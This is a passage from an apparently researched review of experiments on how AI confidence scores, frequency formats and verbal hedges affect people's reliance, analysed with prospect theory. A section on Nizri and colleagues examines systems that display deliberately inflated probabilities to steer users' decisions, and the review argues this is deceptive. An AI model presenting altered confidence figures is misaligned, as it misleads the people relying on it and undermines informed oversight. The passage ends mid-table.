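The size of the percentage mattered much more than the format. Among people who saw only one format, showing 90% raised the acceptance rating by an average of 0.50 points, and showing 65% lowered it by 0.25. The average change was 0.15 for the percentage alone and 0.10 for the percentage with a count, and the difference was not significant (p = .713).

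People were less willing to accept a prediction after seeing that it had a 65% chance of being right, even though that is much better than a coin toss. Presumably they had assumed the chance was higher, as people in the Desert Survival Problem may have done.

A third group saw the percentage first and then the count for every resident. Their acceptance rating was 0.14 points below its starting level after the percentage and 0.16 points above it after the count. The difference fell just short of significance (p = .061), and the order may have contributed to it, since the count always came last. The count also repeated the percentage and added the sample size, so even a clear advantage for the count wouldn't have shown that frequencies work better than percentages giving the same information.

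The number of cases seemed to matter to people who saw only the version with counts. Their acceptance rating rose by 0.43 points when the count was out of 200 and fell by 0.23 when it was out of 20. Statistically minded readers ought to respond this way, but the design allows another explanation. To avoid tiring people, the researchers used only four of the eight possible combinations of prediction, percentage and sample size. The sample of 200 appeared with "at risk" at 90% and "not at risk" at 65%, while the sample of 20 appeared with "at risk" at 65% and "not at risk" at 90%. People may have been reacting to those pairings rather than the sample size. The group that saw only percentages judged the same four residents, so anyone with the data could check whether their ratings followed the same pattern.

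When Zukerman and Maruf asked the third group which format would best help them decide, participants chose the count 90 times out of 116 and the plain percentage 10 times, even though the count had little measurable effect on what they accepted.

The researchers chose the percentages themselves instead of taking them from the model, and they measured how willing people were to accept a prediction, whether or not it was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people got better at spotting wrong predictions.

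*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives more reason to think that format can change behaviour. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then switch to it. When they saw frequencies based on corrected confidence scores, they switched more often where the model's confidence was higher. Switching had no significant relationship with confidence when they saw the raw probability, the corrected probability or no score. This could mean people act on "9 out of 10" more readily than on "90%". However, each null result rests on only about 75 to 105 cases. As in the tissue experiment, a significant result in one group but not in another also doesn't establish a difference between them. The analysis relates switching to the model's confidence rather than to whether its answer was right.

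### Experiments that add a score

Most other studies of numerical scores compare people who see a score with people who don't. The score gives one group extra information, so these studies don't test framing, but they offer evidence on whether such scores help people choose which recommendations to follow.

In an influential early experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), people who saw a confidence score for each case were more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) attribute this to a lack of complementary ability, since people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Like the loan officer who is right on only 60% of the low-scoring applications, they knew when to doubt the AI but had no better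 judgment to fall back on. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating study, the scores had no reliable effect on how often participants followed the model.

The benefit of showing confidence should then depend on how good the classifier is compared with the person. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested this with 135 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For each of 192 images, participants chose a category, saw the classifier's advice, chose again, and then learned the right answer. The classifier was worse than the average person for some participants, about as good for others, and better for the rest. About half of the participants saw only the classifier's top choice. The others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher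 confidence.

With the best classifier, the shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% and reduced the odds that people changed their initial answer by 30%, which suggests that they became more selective. With the worst classifier, it reduced the odds of a correct answer by 23% and raised the odds of a change by 56%. With the middle one, people changed their answers more often, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

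These effects are small. If people would otherwise be right on 80% of images, a 14% increase in the odds takes them to 82%, and a 23% decrease takes them to about 75%. The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty. They are about as narrow as they would be if the roughly 9,000 answers for each classifier were independent, but those answers came from fewer than 50 people, and some people are better than others at recognising distorted photographs. With 20 to 24 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad participants could produce differences of this size.

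Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier did harm because its scores were also the most poorly calibrated. The display may also have contributed, because the shading showed people the classifier's second and third choices as well as its first, and a bad classifier may suggest several plausible wrong answers. An experiment that shaded only the top choice would separate the effect of the score from that of the extra options.

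The experiment also showed that people were less likely to change an answer they were confident in. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same tendency on a different task. People rated their confidence in their own answer on a five-point scale before seeing the AI's, and higher confidence went with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. If the ratio applies to each point on the scale, a person with a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. People who misjudge how much they know can therefore still make a bad decision when the AI gives them a good score.

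*Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, found that showing a confidence score made almost no difference. Seventy-four people, mostly students, each checked 160 labels a classifier had given to photographs, and could replace any they thought were wrong. Half of the labels were wrong. The researchers cropped and blurred half of the photographs to make the labels harder to check. Everyone used four versions of the display: one without a score, one that coloured the label red, yellow or green, one with a percentage, and one with a bar graph of the classifier's five most likely labels.

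Trust did not differ significantly between the versions (p = .18). On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 44.7 without a score, 45.6 with colours, 47.5 with a percentage and 45.3 with the graph. People accepted 45% to 47% of labels with every version.

The scores also didn't help people tell right labels from wrong ones. With clear photographs, people had little room to improve, as they accepted 87% of the right labels and only 7% of the wrong ones. With blurred photographs, they accepted 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones, so a useful score could have helped much more. But the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong labels did not depend significantly on the display. People did pay some attention to the scores. They spent about 19 seconds on each photograph with the graph, compared with 16 seconds without a score, and only 7% of them named the version without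 a score as their favourite. As with the counts in the heart disease study, people's preferences were a poor guide to what changed their decisions.

#### A plot of the spread in a classifier's scores

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) tested a display closer to an interval. Thirty licensed pharmacists in the United States checked whether the pills in a bottle matched a reference picture, with help from an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. Its classifier ran 50 times on each image, producing slightly different probabilities for its prediction. Half of the pharmacists saw a histogram of those probabilities, in which a single green bar meant the runs agreed and a spread of green, yellow and red meant they did not. The other half saw only the recommendation.

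After each of 100 bottles, the pharmacists learned whether it was correctly filled and rated their trust in the AI. Those with the histogram trusted the AI more by the end (p = .04). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence that the histogram raises trust. A two-tailed test, which also counts evidence that it lowers trust, would give a p-value of about .07. Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, but the difference was not significant.

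Ratings taken after individual bottles show that when the AI correctly approved a bottle, trust rose more among pharmacists who could see the histogram than among those who could not. When it correctly rejected one, trust fell among pharmacists with the histogram and rose among those without it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the histograms looked. Every correct approval came with a solid green bar, but 16 of the 22 correct rejections came with a spread of mixed colours, which may have made the pharmacists doubt the AI.

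That doubt had some basis. The AI was right about 60 of the 62 bottles it approved (97%), but only 22 of the 38 it rejected (58%). The histograms for rejections were therefore a fair warning that these recommendations should be checked. One pharmacist said that a yellow and red plot made them slow down, and that this could be helpful.

We don't know whether the second look led to better decisions, because the researchers analysed trust but not the pharmacists' accuracy. Rechecking every rejected bottle might help a pharmacist catch the AI's 16 false alarms, or it might lead her to accept some of the 22 bottles that really were wrong, and the trust ratings would look the same in both cases.

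### Doubt expressed in words

A language model can express uncertainty in the answer itself, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This makes the answer seem less likely to be right, but doesn't specify how much less likely. Unlike a percentage, the phrase also has a grammatical subject, "I".

In 2024 Kim, Liao and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied pharmacists) tested whether it matters if a hedge is in the first person. They had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Some saw answers with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but..."), and others saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, but this alone doesn't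 show that first-person hedges have a stronger effect.

Kim, Liao and colleagues reported that first-person hedges made people more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, but Poelitz and colleagues cite the same experiment as one in which hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. The original report should carry more weight. Even so, a gain in accuracy would not prove that people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because when a system is often wrong, people can also make fewer mistakes by rejecting more of its answers, right and wrong alike.

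In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, averaging about 5.9 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They were more confident when the AI's advice was correct too, but this effect was much smaller (partial eta squared = .03, against .12 for certainty). Adding an explanation of either the uncertainty or the verdict did not affect participants' confidence. An AI that expresses high certainty in incorrect advice could therefore make people more confident in a wrong decision.

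#### Hedges in the right and the wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates discernment from general caution. They used recordings of a person and a language model solving a puzzle together. Only the person could see the finished pattern, and only the model could see the 24 loose pieces. The person would ask for a piece, such as the pink spiral, and the model had to pick one and place it, sometimes with two pink spirals to choose from. The person could not see which piece the model had placed.

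These exchanges were shown to 210 people in the UK, who judged each of the model's moves as if they were the person giving instructions. They could accept the move, undo it, ask the model to explain or check it, or give a more specific instruction. Of the moves, 36% were right.

Each participant saw one of five versions. The first showed the model's original message about the move, which was often as vague as the instruction. The second added a precise description of the piece. The third added hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which the researchers could do only because they knew the answers. The fourth used the same wording for its hedges but added them wherever the model's uncertainty was high. The fifth showed the original message and a view of the board.

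| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a good deal, even though it included no information about confidence, because a person who had asked for a pink spiral could see that "a blue spiral" was a mistake.

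The hedged versions also included the precise description, so the effect of hedging is the difference between them and the precise description alone. Hedging only the wrong moves lowered acceptance of those moves by 21 points and of right moves by 5, so people became better at telling the two apart. The small drop for right moves might be chance, or the hedges might have made people a little more suspicious of the unhedged moves too.

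Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty had the opposite effect. People became more cautious but worse at telling right moves from wrong ones: acceptance of right moves fell by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7, so the gap between the two shrank from 21.5 points to 10. A researcher who compared this version with the original message would have seen the gap grow from 0.7 points to 10 and might have credited the hedges with an improvement that came from the description.

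Both kinds of hedge made the model sound about equally unsure, but only the well-placed hedges were worth heeding. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model's apparent confidence at 58.5 when the hedges were on wrong moves and 56.6 when they followed the model's uncertainty, compared with 85.7 for the precise description alone.

This experiment also shows why people's accuracy alone can mislead. Because 36% of the moves were right, a person who rejected every move would judge 64% correctly. People who read the precise description and no hedges judged about 56% correctly, even though they could to some extent tell right moves from wrong ones, which someone who rejects every move does not do.

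The participants only watched recordings, so they lost nothing by asking the model a needless question. In a live task, where every check takes time, they might have ignored more of the hedges.

#### Why the model's own hedges were misplaced

To decide where to hedge, the researchers asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the intended one. Across 554 moves, its answers were fairly well calibrated on average. It gave its chosen piece an average 55% chance of being right, and 53% of those choices were right. By contrast, the probabilities the model computed while choosing a piece averaged 97%.

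But a score that is right on average may still be poor at sorting individual cases. Given a right move and a wrong move picked at random, a good score should be higher for the right one. The model's stated beliefs were higher for the right move about 65% of the time across all the moves. On the moves in the human study, which came from the first two puzzles and were harder, this fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

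Poelitz and colleagues found part of the reason by varying the instructions and the pieces, in tests that also included the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Vaguer instructions led all three models to make more errors and become more uncertain. Adding pieces that looked like the intended one raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed uncertainty. Often the model moved its highest probability to a look-alike and was nearly as confident in it as it had been in the right piece. Hedges based on such a score would alert people to vague instructions, which they might notice themselves, but would mostly miss the look-alikes, which they could not see.

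## How people misjudge stated probabilities

A loan officer who reads that a recommendation is 80% likely to be right may not treat the chance as 80%. When people choose between gambles, they often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Psychologists call this probability weighting, and it is one of the two parts of prospect theory that might explain why the wording of an accuracy figure matters. But the usual formula for it predicts that people will think better of a system described as 20% wrong than of one described as 80% correct, the opposite of what attribute framing predicts.

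### The weighting formula

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, replaced probabilities with decision weights, which describe how much each probability counts in a person's choice. The weights were generally lower than the probabilities, except when the probabilities were low. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and allowed different weights for gains and losses. Their formula for the weight of a probability *p* is:

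$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The parameter γ (gamma) sets the strength of the distortion. At γ = 1 there is none, and the weight equals the probability. Nizri and colleagues, who used the formula to alter a classifier's scores, took γ = 0.71 from an international survey that had estimated it for people in the United States. With that value, the weight of 80% is:

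$$w(0.8) = \frac{0.853}{(0.853 + 0.319)^{1.408}} = \frac{0.853}{1.251} \approx 0.68$$

The weight of 20% has the same denominator, so it is 0.319 / 1.251, or about 0.25. Someone with these weights who values money in proportion to its amount would be equally happy with an 80% chance of winning $100 or $68 for certain. They would value a 20% chance of $100 at about $25, which is more than the $20 they would win on average.

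### What the formula predicts about framing

A classifier that is right 80% of the time looks better when it is described by its error rate, because people shrink the 80% by more than they inflate the 20%. A loan officer who reads "80% correct" might treat it as 68%. If she reads "20% wrong" instead, she might treat it as 25%, which implies that the classifier is right about 75% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

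| True accuracy | Weight of the percent correct | Weight of the percent wrong | Accuracy implied by the percent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 46% | 54% |
| 80% | 68% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | 86% | 11% | 89% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 96% |

The error frame comes out ahead in every row. This has to happen, because the formula gives the two weights a sum of

$$w(p) + w(1-p) = \bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1 - 1/\gamma}$$

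When γ is below 1, the expression in brackets is greater than 1 and its exponent is negative, so the sum is less than 1. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the weights add up to about 94%, so the two frames differ by about 6 percentage points.

If people trust a classifier more when they read "80% correct", probability weighting is not the reason. A simpler explanation would be the pleasant associations of "correct", which would have to outweigh any effect of the weighting.

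### How far the prediction depends on the formula

The idea that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones does not by itself favour either frame. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), a paper on how an algorithm might steer the people it advises, distinguishes the curvature of a weighting function from its elevation. Curvature determines how well someone tells middling probabilities apart, and elevation is how high the whole curve sits.

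Someone who treats 80% as 70% and 20% as 30% overweights the small probability and underweights the large one, but will judge a machine to be 70% accurate whether told that it is right 80% of the time or wrong 20% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's formula predicts that the machine will seem more accurate when its error rate is stated, but only because the formula's curve is low overall. At γ = 0.71, it underweights every probability above about 39%, including 50%.

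The prediction also assumes that the same γ applies to both frames. If people treat "correct" as a gain and "wrong" as a loss, they may weight the two differently. Someone who took the percent correct at face value but weighted the percent wrong with γ = 0.71 would judge the classifier to be 80% accurate in the correct frame and 75% accurate in the error frame, so it would seem more accurate in the correct frame. The formula doesn't specify which γ to use, and a person who only rates a classifier has neither gained nor lost anything.

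A deeper problem is that decision weights don't measure beliefs. Someone who would swap an 80% chance of $100 for $68 may know that the chance is 80% but dislike the risk, or care less about the last few dollars than the first few. Researchers who estimate weights from gambles or investments have to separate the effect of the probability from the effect of how people value money, which they can't do from a single choice. Suppose someone weights every probability accurately but values a sum of money in proportion to the sum raised to the power 0.88. They would accept about $78 for the 80% gamble. An observer who assumed that they valued money in proportion to its amount would wrongly conclude that they treat 80% as 78%.

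Even well-estimated probability weights only describe how people make choices about money. Applying them to the accuracy and error frames also assumes that people treat a stated accuracy or error rate like the odds of a gamble, and that when given an error rate, they subtract its weighted value from 100% to judge accuracy.

### A comparison with the tissue experiment

The students' estimates in the tissue experiment look surprisingly like the formula's predictions. After 60 recommendations, Vicente and Matute asked the students what percentage had been wrong. The table compares their average answers with the weights at γ = 0.71. For students who had read no figure, the table uses the AI's real error rate of 16.7%.

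| What students read | Error rate implied by the formula | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 25% | 27.3% |
| 80% correct | 32% | 35% |
| No figure | 23% | 22.3% |

The order matches, and each prediction is within about three points of the students' average. Nobody adjusted γ to fit these data. But the comparison illustrates the prediction rather than testing it, because Vicente and Matute didn't set out to study probability weighting, and the students had watched the AI at work before they answered.

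The gap between the two frames is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from less than 1 point to about 15. That range is compatible with the 6 points that the formula predicts, but also with much smaller or larger gaps. If a few students in the "correct" frame confused right with wrong when they answered, that alone could explain the gap.

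The students' decisions don't fit the explanation well either. If weighting made the AI seem more accurate in the error frame, students in that frame should have followed its wrong advice more often. If anything, they followed it less. Whatever produced the students' estimates apparently did not affect their reliance on the AI in the same way.

In a proper test, researchers would ask people for an estimate right after they read the figure, before they see any recommendations. Researchers would ask half of each group how often the system is right and the other half how often it is wrong, so that people who misread the question would not all bias the results in the same direction.

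### How newcomers read a machine's confidence scores

People's judgements of an AI suggest that the curve for confidence scores may sit higher than the one for gambles. In an online experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by working out what the confidence scores meant.

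Li and Steyvers fitted a curve to the judgements, with one parameter for baseline trust and one for sensitivity to the score. On average, people initially treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. The same averages imply that they treated 20% as about 41%, 80% as about 83%, and 90% as about 89%. They overweighted the low scores, as prospect theory predicts, but hardly underweighted the high ones, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's formula would have turned 80% into 68%.

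These starting points are rough. People differed widely in their initial sensitivity to the scores, and the model assumes that someone who believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right will judge it correct 80% of the time. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would judge it correct every time. Still, these results show little sign that people discount an AI's high scores when they first see them.

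*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* gives another reason to distinguish how people weight probabilities from what they believe those probabilities are. Participants could earn money by deciding whether to trust financial forecasts from a human analyst or a machine-learning one. They responded too little to changes in the likelihood that a forecast was accurate, about equally for both kinds of analyst. But they expected the machine to be more accurate, and that expectation predicted greater trust in it. If the same holds for other systems, a designer who wants to know why people trust a machine more or less than a person should first look at how accurate they believe the machine is.

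### Altering the scores to offset the weighting

Nizri and colleagues turned the theory into a design. If people treat a displayed 90% as 80%, they reasoned, then a program should display 90% when the true chance is 80%. This requires the inverse of the weighting function, which gives the number to display for each true probability. The inverse has no simple formula, so they used an approximation:

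$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. They then prepared five versions of each network's probabilities:

- the network's original probabilities;
- calibrated probabilities;
- calibrated probabilities altered with the inverse formula;
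- original probabilities altered with the inverse formula;
- probabilities like those in the third version, but followed by outcomes that a computer picked at random.

Each participant saw only one version. In the rain task, people rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to cancel their outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. The only other thing they knew about the weather on those days was that it rained on about half the days in that place and season.

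In the loan task, 35 people per version read about the borrower and the loan for each of 20 applications, and rated how likely they were to approve it before seeing the predicted chance of repayment. They could then change their rating. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if the borrower defaulted, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 worked the other way round, and a 3 earned nothing.

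For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the ratings, then averaged these correlations within each version. Probabilities that were both calibrated and altered gave the highest average in both tasks. Nizri and colleagues report that this version significantly outperformed every other, except the altered original probabilities in the loan task. Calibration alone slightly raised the average correlation in the rain task and slightly lowered it in the loan task.

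In the loan task, too, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions with real outcomes. They also did not change significantly from the first case to the last in either task.

#### Overshooting at high probabilities

The approximate formula gives values that are too high at the top of the scale. To make someone with γ = 0.71 treat a number as 80%, a program should display 90.9%. The approximation gives 94.3%, which that person would treat as about 85%. For a true chance of 90%, the exact answer is 97.0%, but the approximation gives 99.8%. For true chances above about 90.6%, the approximation gives values over 100%, which a program would have to cap at 100%.

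Nizri and colleagues report that the approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average. These figures are consistent with that, because the approximation is very accurate for low probabilities. It converts a true 20% to 13.4%, and the exact answer is 13.5%. But it is off by about three points at the high probabilities where people are most likely to act on a forecast. A computer can find the exact inverse by trying values until the weighting function returns the right one, so the approximation isn't needed.

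In their summary of prospect theory, they also mistakenly write that people often seek risk when facing gains and avoid it when facing losses, and they call this loss aversion. *Advances in Prospect Theory* describes a fourfold pattern. When probabilities are high, people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, so many would take a sure $75 over an 80% chance of $100. When probabilities are low, the pattern reverses, which is why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. Loss aversion is the separate tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The mistake doesn't affect the experiment, since the altered scores depend only on the weighting formula.

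#### A simpler explanation of the result

The higher correlation doesn't show that people weight probabilities as prospect theory predicts. The alteration pushes most numbers towards 0% or 100%, and more extreme numbers can raise a correlation even among people who take every number at face value.

Suppose half of the days have a 20% chance of rain and half have an 80% chance. The altered forecasts for these days are 13% and 94%, so the gap between them grows from 60 points to 81. Suppose also that people don't distort the probabilities, so their ratings rise in proportion to the number they see, and that the random variation in their ratings stays the same. If their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the calibrated scores, the correlation would still rise to about 0.71 with the altered ones.

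Nizri and colleagues argue that the displayed numbers alone cannot explain the result, because the version with random outcomes used similar numbers and produced a significantly lower correlation. But people in that group saw dry days follow forecasts of 94% about half the time, so they had good reason to stop paying attention to the forecasts. The comparison shows that people noticed when forecasts were worthless, which would happen whether or not they weight probabilities. A better control would spread the numbers out by the same amount using a formula unrelated to prospect theory. If it worked just as well, the benefit would come from the spread.

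A higher correlation with the scores doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. In the loan task, someone who wanted the largest bonus and trusted the scores should have given a 5 to every application with more than a 50% chance of repayment and a 1 to every application with less. At 80%, a rating of 5 earns 6 cents on average, while a rating of 4 earns 3. But ratings of only 1 and 5 would correlate less with the scores than ratings that rose gradually from 1 to 5 as the scores rose. Nizri and colleagues report an average bonus of $0.31 across the whole experiment. Comparing bonuses between versions would have shown whether the altered scores helped anyone earn more.

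### Whether to show people an altered number

A designer could defend the altered scores by arguing that a number is useful only for what people do with it. If people act on 91% as they should act on 80%, then showing them a true probability of 80% leaves them too cautious, and showing 91% brings them closer to the decision that 80% warrants. Nizri and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved the accuracy of people's final decisions.

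The altered number is false in its ordinary meaning. A 94% chance of rain means that it will rain on 94 of 100 such days, but when the display shows 94%, it will rain on 80. The researchers first reduced the network's calibration error to less than one percentage point, then added an error of 14 points to every forecast of 80%. The altered number will mislead people who distort probabilities less than average or who calculate with them.

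Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on each default. It should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. An applicant with an 80% chance would cost it $1,000 on average. Now suppose the machine shows the loan officer 94.3% instead of 80%, to correct for a bias in her judgement. If she puts 94.3% into her spreadsheet, she will expect a profit of $430 and approve the loan. The alteration misleads her because the spreadsheet doesn't have the bias it was meant to correct.

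*Decision-aid or Controller?* suggests an algorithm that learns how a particular decision maker weights probabilities and adjusts its recommendations accordingly. This would avoid applying the correction to people who don't need it. But two loan officers could then see different chances of repayment for the same applicant, and neither could check the other's work or compare either number with the bank's records.

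The weighting may not be a mistake. If someone misreads 80% as 68%, altering the number helps them see the facts. If they understand the 80% but are reluctant to rely on it, perhaps because they would have to explain a failure to their manager, altering the number overrides their preference without telling them. Choices between gambles can't easily distinguish these cases, and Nizri and colleagues' correlations can't either. A company could also use the same formula just to make people rely on its product more.

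Telling users that the displayed probabilities are altered would remove the dishonesty but probably also the effect, because a person who reads "we display 94% when the chance is 80%" can go back to thinking about 80%. Hiding the alteration is hard to reconcile with the European Union's AI Act, which, as Vicente and Matute describe it, requires people to understand the reliability of any AI tool that supports their decisions. The case for altered scores would be stronger if experiments had shown that they lead to better decisions than honest scores, but so far the rain and loan tasks have shown only that people's ratings follow the altered scores more closely.

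Designers have other ways to help people use a score. They can leave the probability alone and put the advice in the recommendation, for example by displaying an 80% chance of rain with a suggestion to move the party indoors. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes changing the scores, while keeping them truthful, to account for the person's confidence in her own prediction. Suppose 80% of loan applicants with a score of 80% repay, but the share is 90% among those the loan officer already favoured and 70% among those she doubted. The score is calibrated overall, but too low for the first group and too high for the second. Calibrating it separately within each group would give her scores of 90% and 70%, both of which are true. In data from four tasks, classifiers whose scores were better aligned with people's own confidence in this way supported better decisions.

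### What happens when people learn the true frequencies

An altered score can work as intended only while people take it at face value. Someone who sees enough outcomes will discover that it rains on only 80% of the days marked 94%, and may start reading 94% as 80%. The correction then no longer works, and the person also knows that the program's scores are inflated.

The main result of Li and Steyvers's dot experiment is that people can quickly learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. Each participant made 50 judgements, found out after each one whether the AI had been right, and earned a cent for every correct judgement. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy. The table gives the share of correct judgements at the beginning and the end.

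| The AI's confidence | First 10 judgements | Last 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who saw inflated scores did as well as people who saw standard ones. According to the fitted model, they first treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right, but by the end they treated it as about a 13% chance. They also became much more sensitive to differences between scores. Their baseline trust changed more after the AI was wrong than after it was right. Among people who saw scores that were too low, baseline trust changed more after the AI was right.

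Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Among people shown them, 44% were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 judgements, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The scores altered by Nizri and colleagues keep almost the same order as the originals, so they are the kind that people can learn to read.

However, learning would take longer with altered weather forecasts than with the dots. In the dot task, Li and Steyvers made the scores so informative that an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. A 94% forecast of rain when the true chance is 80% is harder to detect. Over five such days, there is a 67% chance that at least one stays dry, but there would be a 25% chance of that even if the forecasts were accurate. Over 50 such days, a person should see about ten dry ones when the forecasts implied three. Participants in the rain task saw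 only 20 days, with many different forecasts, so the experiment probably ended before most people could have noticed the distortion.

People would notice the error sooner in the most extreme forecasts. A true 90% chance of rain appears as 99.8%, which a display without decimals would round to 100%. One in ten of those days will be dry, and a single dry day proves a forecast of 100% wrong.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate scores themselves, designers may not need to put calibration ahead of goals such as accuracy. That depends on people getting feedback as fast and complete as the study's participants had. People who hear a rain forecast find out the next day whether it rained, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and she never learns whether the applicants she rejected would have. She therefore has little chance to notice if the scores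 are too high.

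## Whether errors move trust more than successes, and why

Researchers often find that when people watch a classifier work, one error lowers their trust by more than one success raises it. One possible reason is loss aversion, a main part of prospect theory. People give losses extra weight, so errors may count for more. But someone who isn't loss averse could react the same way simply because she expected the classifier to be right.

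### The value function

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often what they already have. The value function gives the subjective value of a gain or loss of size *x*:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated α (alpha) at 0.88 and λ (lambda) at 2.25. Because α is below 1, a second $100 matters a little less than the first. The loss weight λ makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Losing $100 therefore has a value of about −129, and a win must be about $251 to offset it. Leaving probability weighting aside, someone with these values would refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss for a smaller win.

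People differ, and estimates of the loss weight vary. *Humanline* (2025), a paper that applies prospect theory to training language models, notes that the formula describes the majority of people in such studies. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss weight of 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102). *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) lists lower figures from two smaller reviews: 1.31 for gambles with both gains and losses, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for consumers' choices between brands.

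### How often a system must be right to break even

Suppose the loan officer counts each right recommendation as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of 1, which she weights at 2.25. A system that is right with probability *p* breaks even when its gains balance its weighted losses:

$$p = 2.25\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 69\%$$

Suppose a user gives each error 2.25 times the weight of a success. Ten recommendations from a classifier that is right 80% of the time are then worth 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 to her. Ten from a classifier that is right 60% of the time are worth 6 − 9 = −3, so she would rather do without it, although it is right more often than not. Her break-even point is 69% accuracy. It falls to 66% with the average loss weight from Brown and colleagues, and to 57% with a weight of 1.31.

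People can weight errors heavily without being loss averse. The bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, so a loan officer has to be right on 90% of approvals just to break even. If she were loss averse and weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains, she would insist on about 95%.

#### The choice of reference point

The 69% figure depends on treating a right recommendation as a gain and a wrong one as an equally large loss. This is natural if the loan officer compares the classifier with having no recommendation, but she might compare it with something else.

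A user might expect a classifier to be perfect. Correct recommendations would then meet her expectations without raising her trust, while each error would lower it, so her trust in any classifier that makes errors would fall overall.

A user told that a machine is 80% reliable might compare each recommendation with that figure. If a right recommendation counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, she expects 0.8 on average. A success exceeds that by 0.2, and an error falls short by 0.8.

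She might also compare the classifier with her own judgement, which is right 70% of the time. A right recommendation helps her only in the 30% of cases where she would have been wrong, and a wrong one hurts her only in the 70% where she would have been right. This assumes she follows every recommendation and her errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

| What she compares the classifier with | Average value of a right recommendation | Average value of a wrong recommendation | Accuracy needed to break even |
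|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | +1 | −2.25 | 69% |
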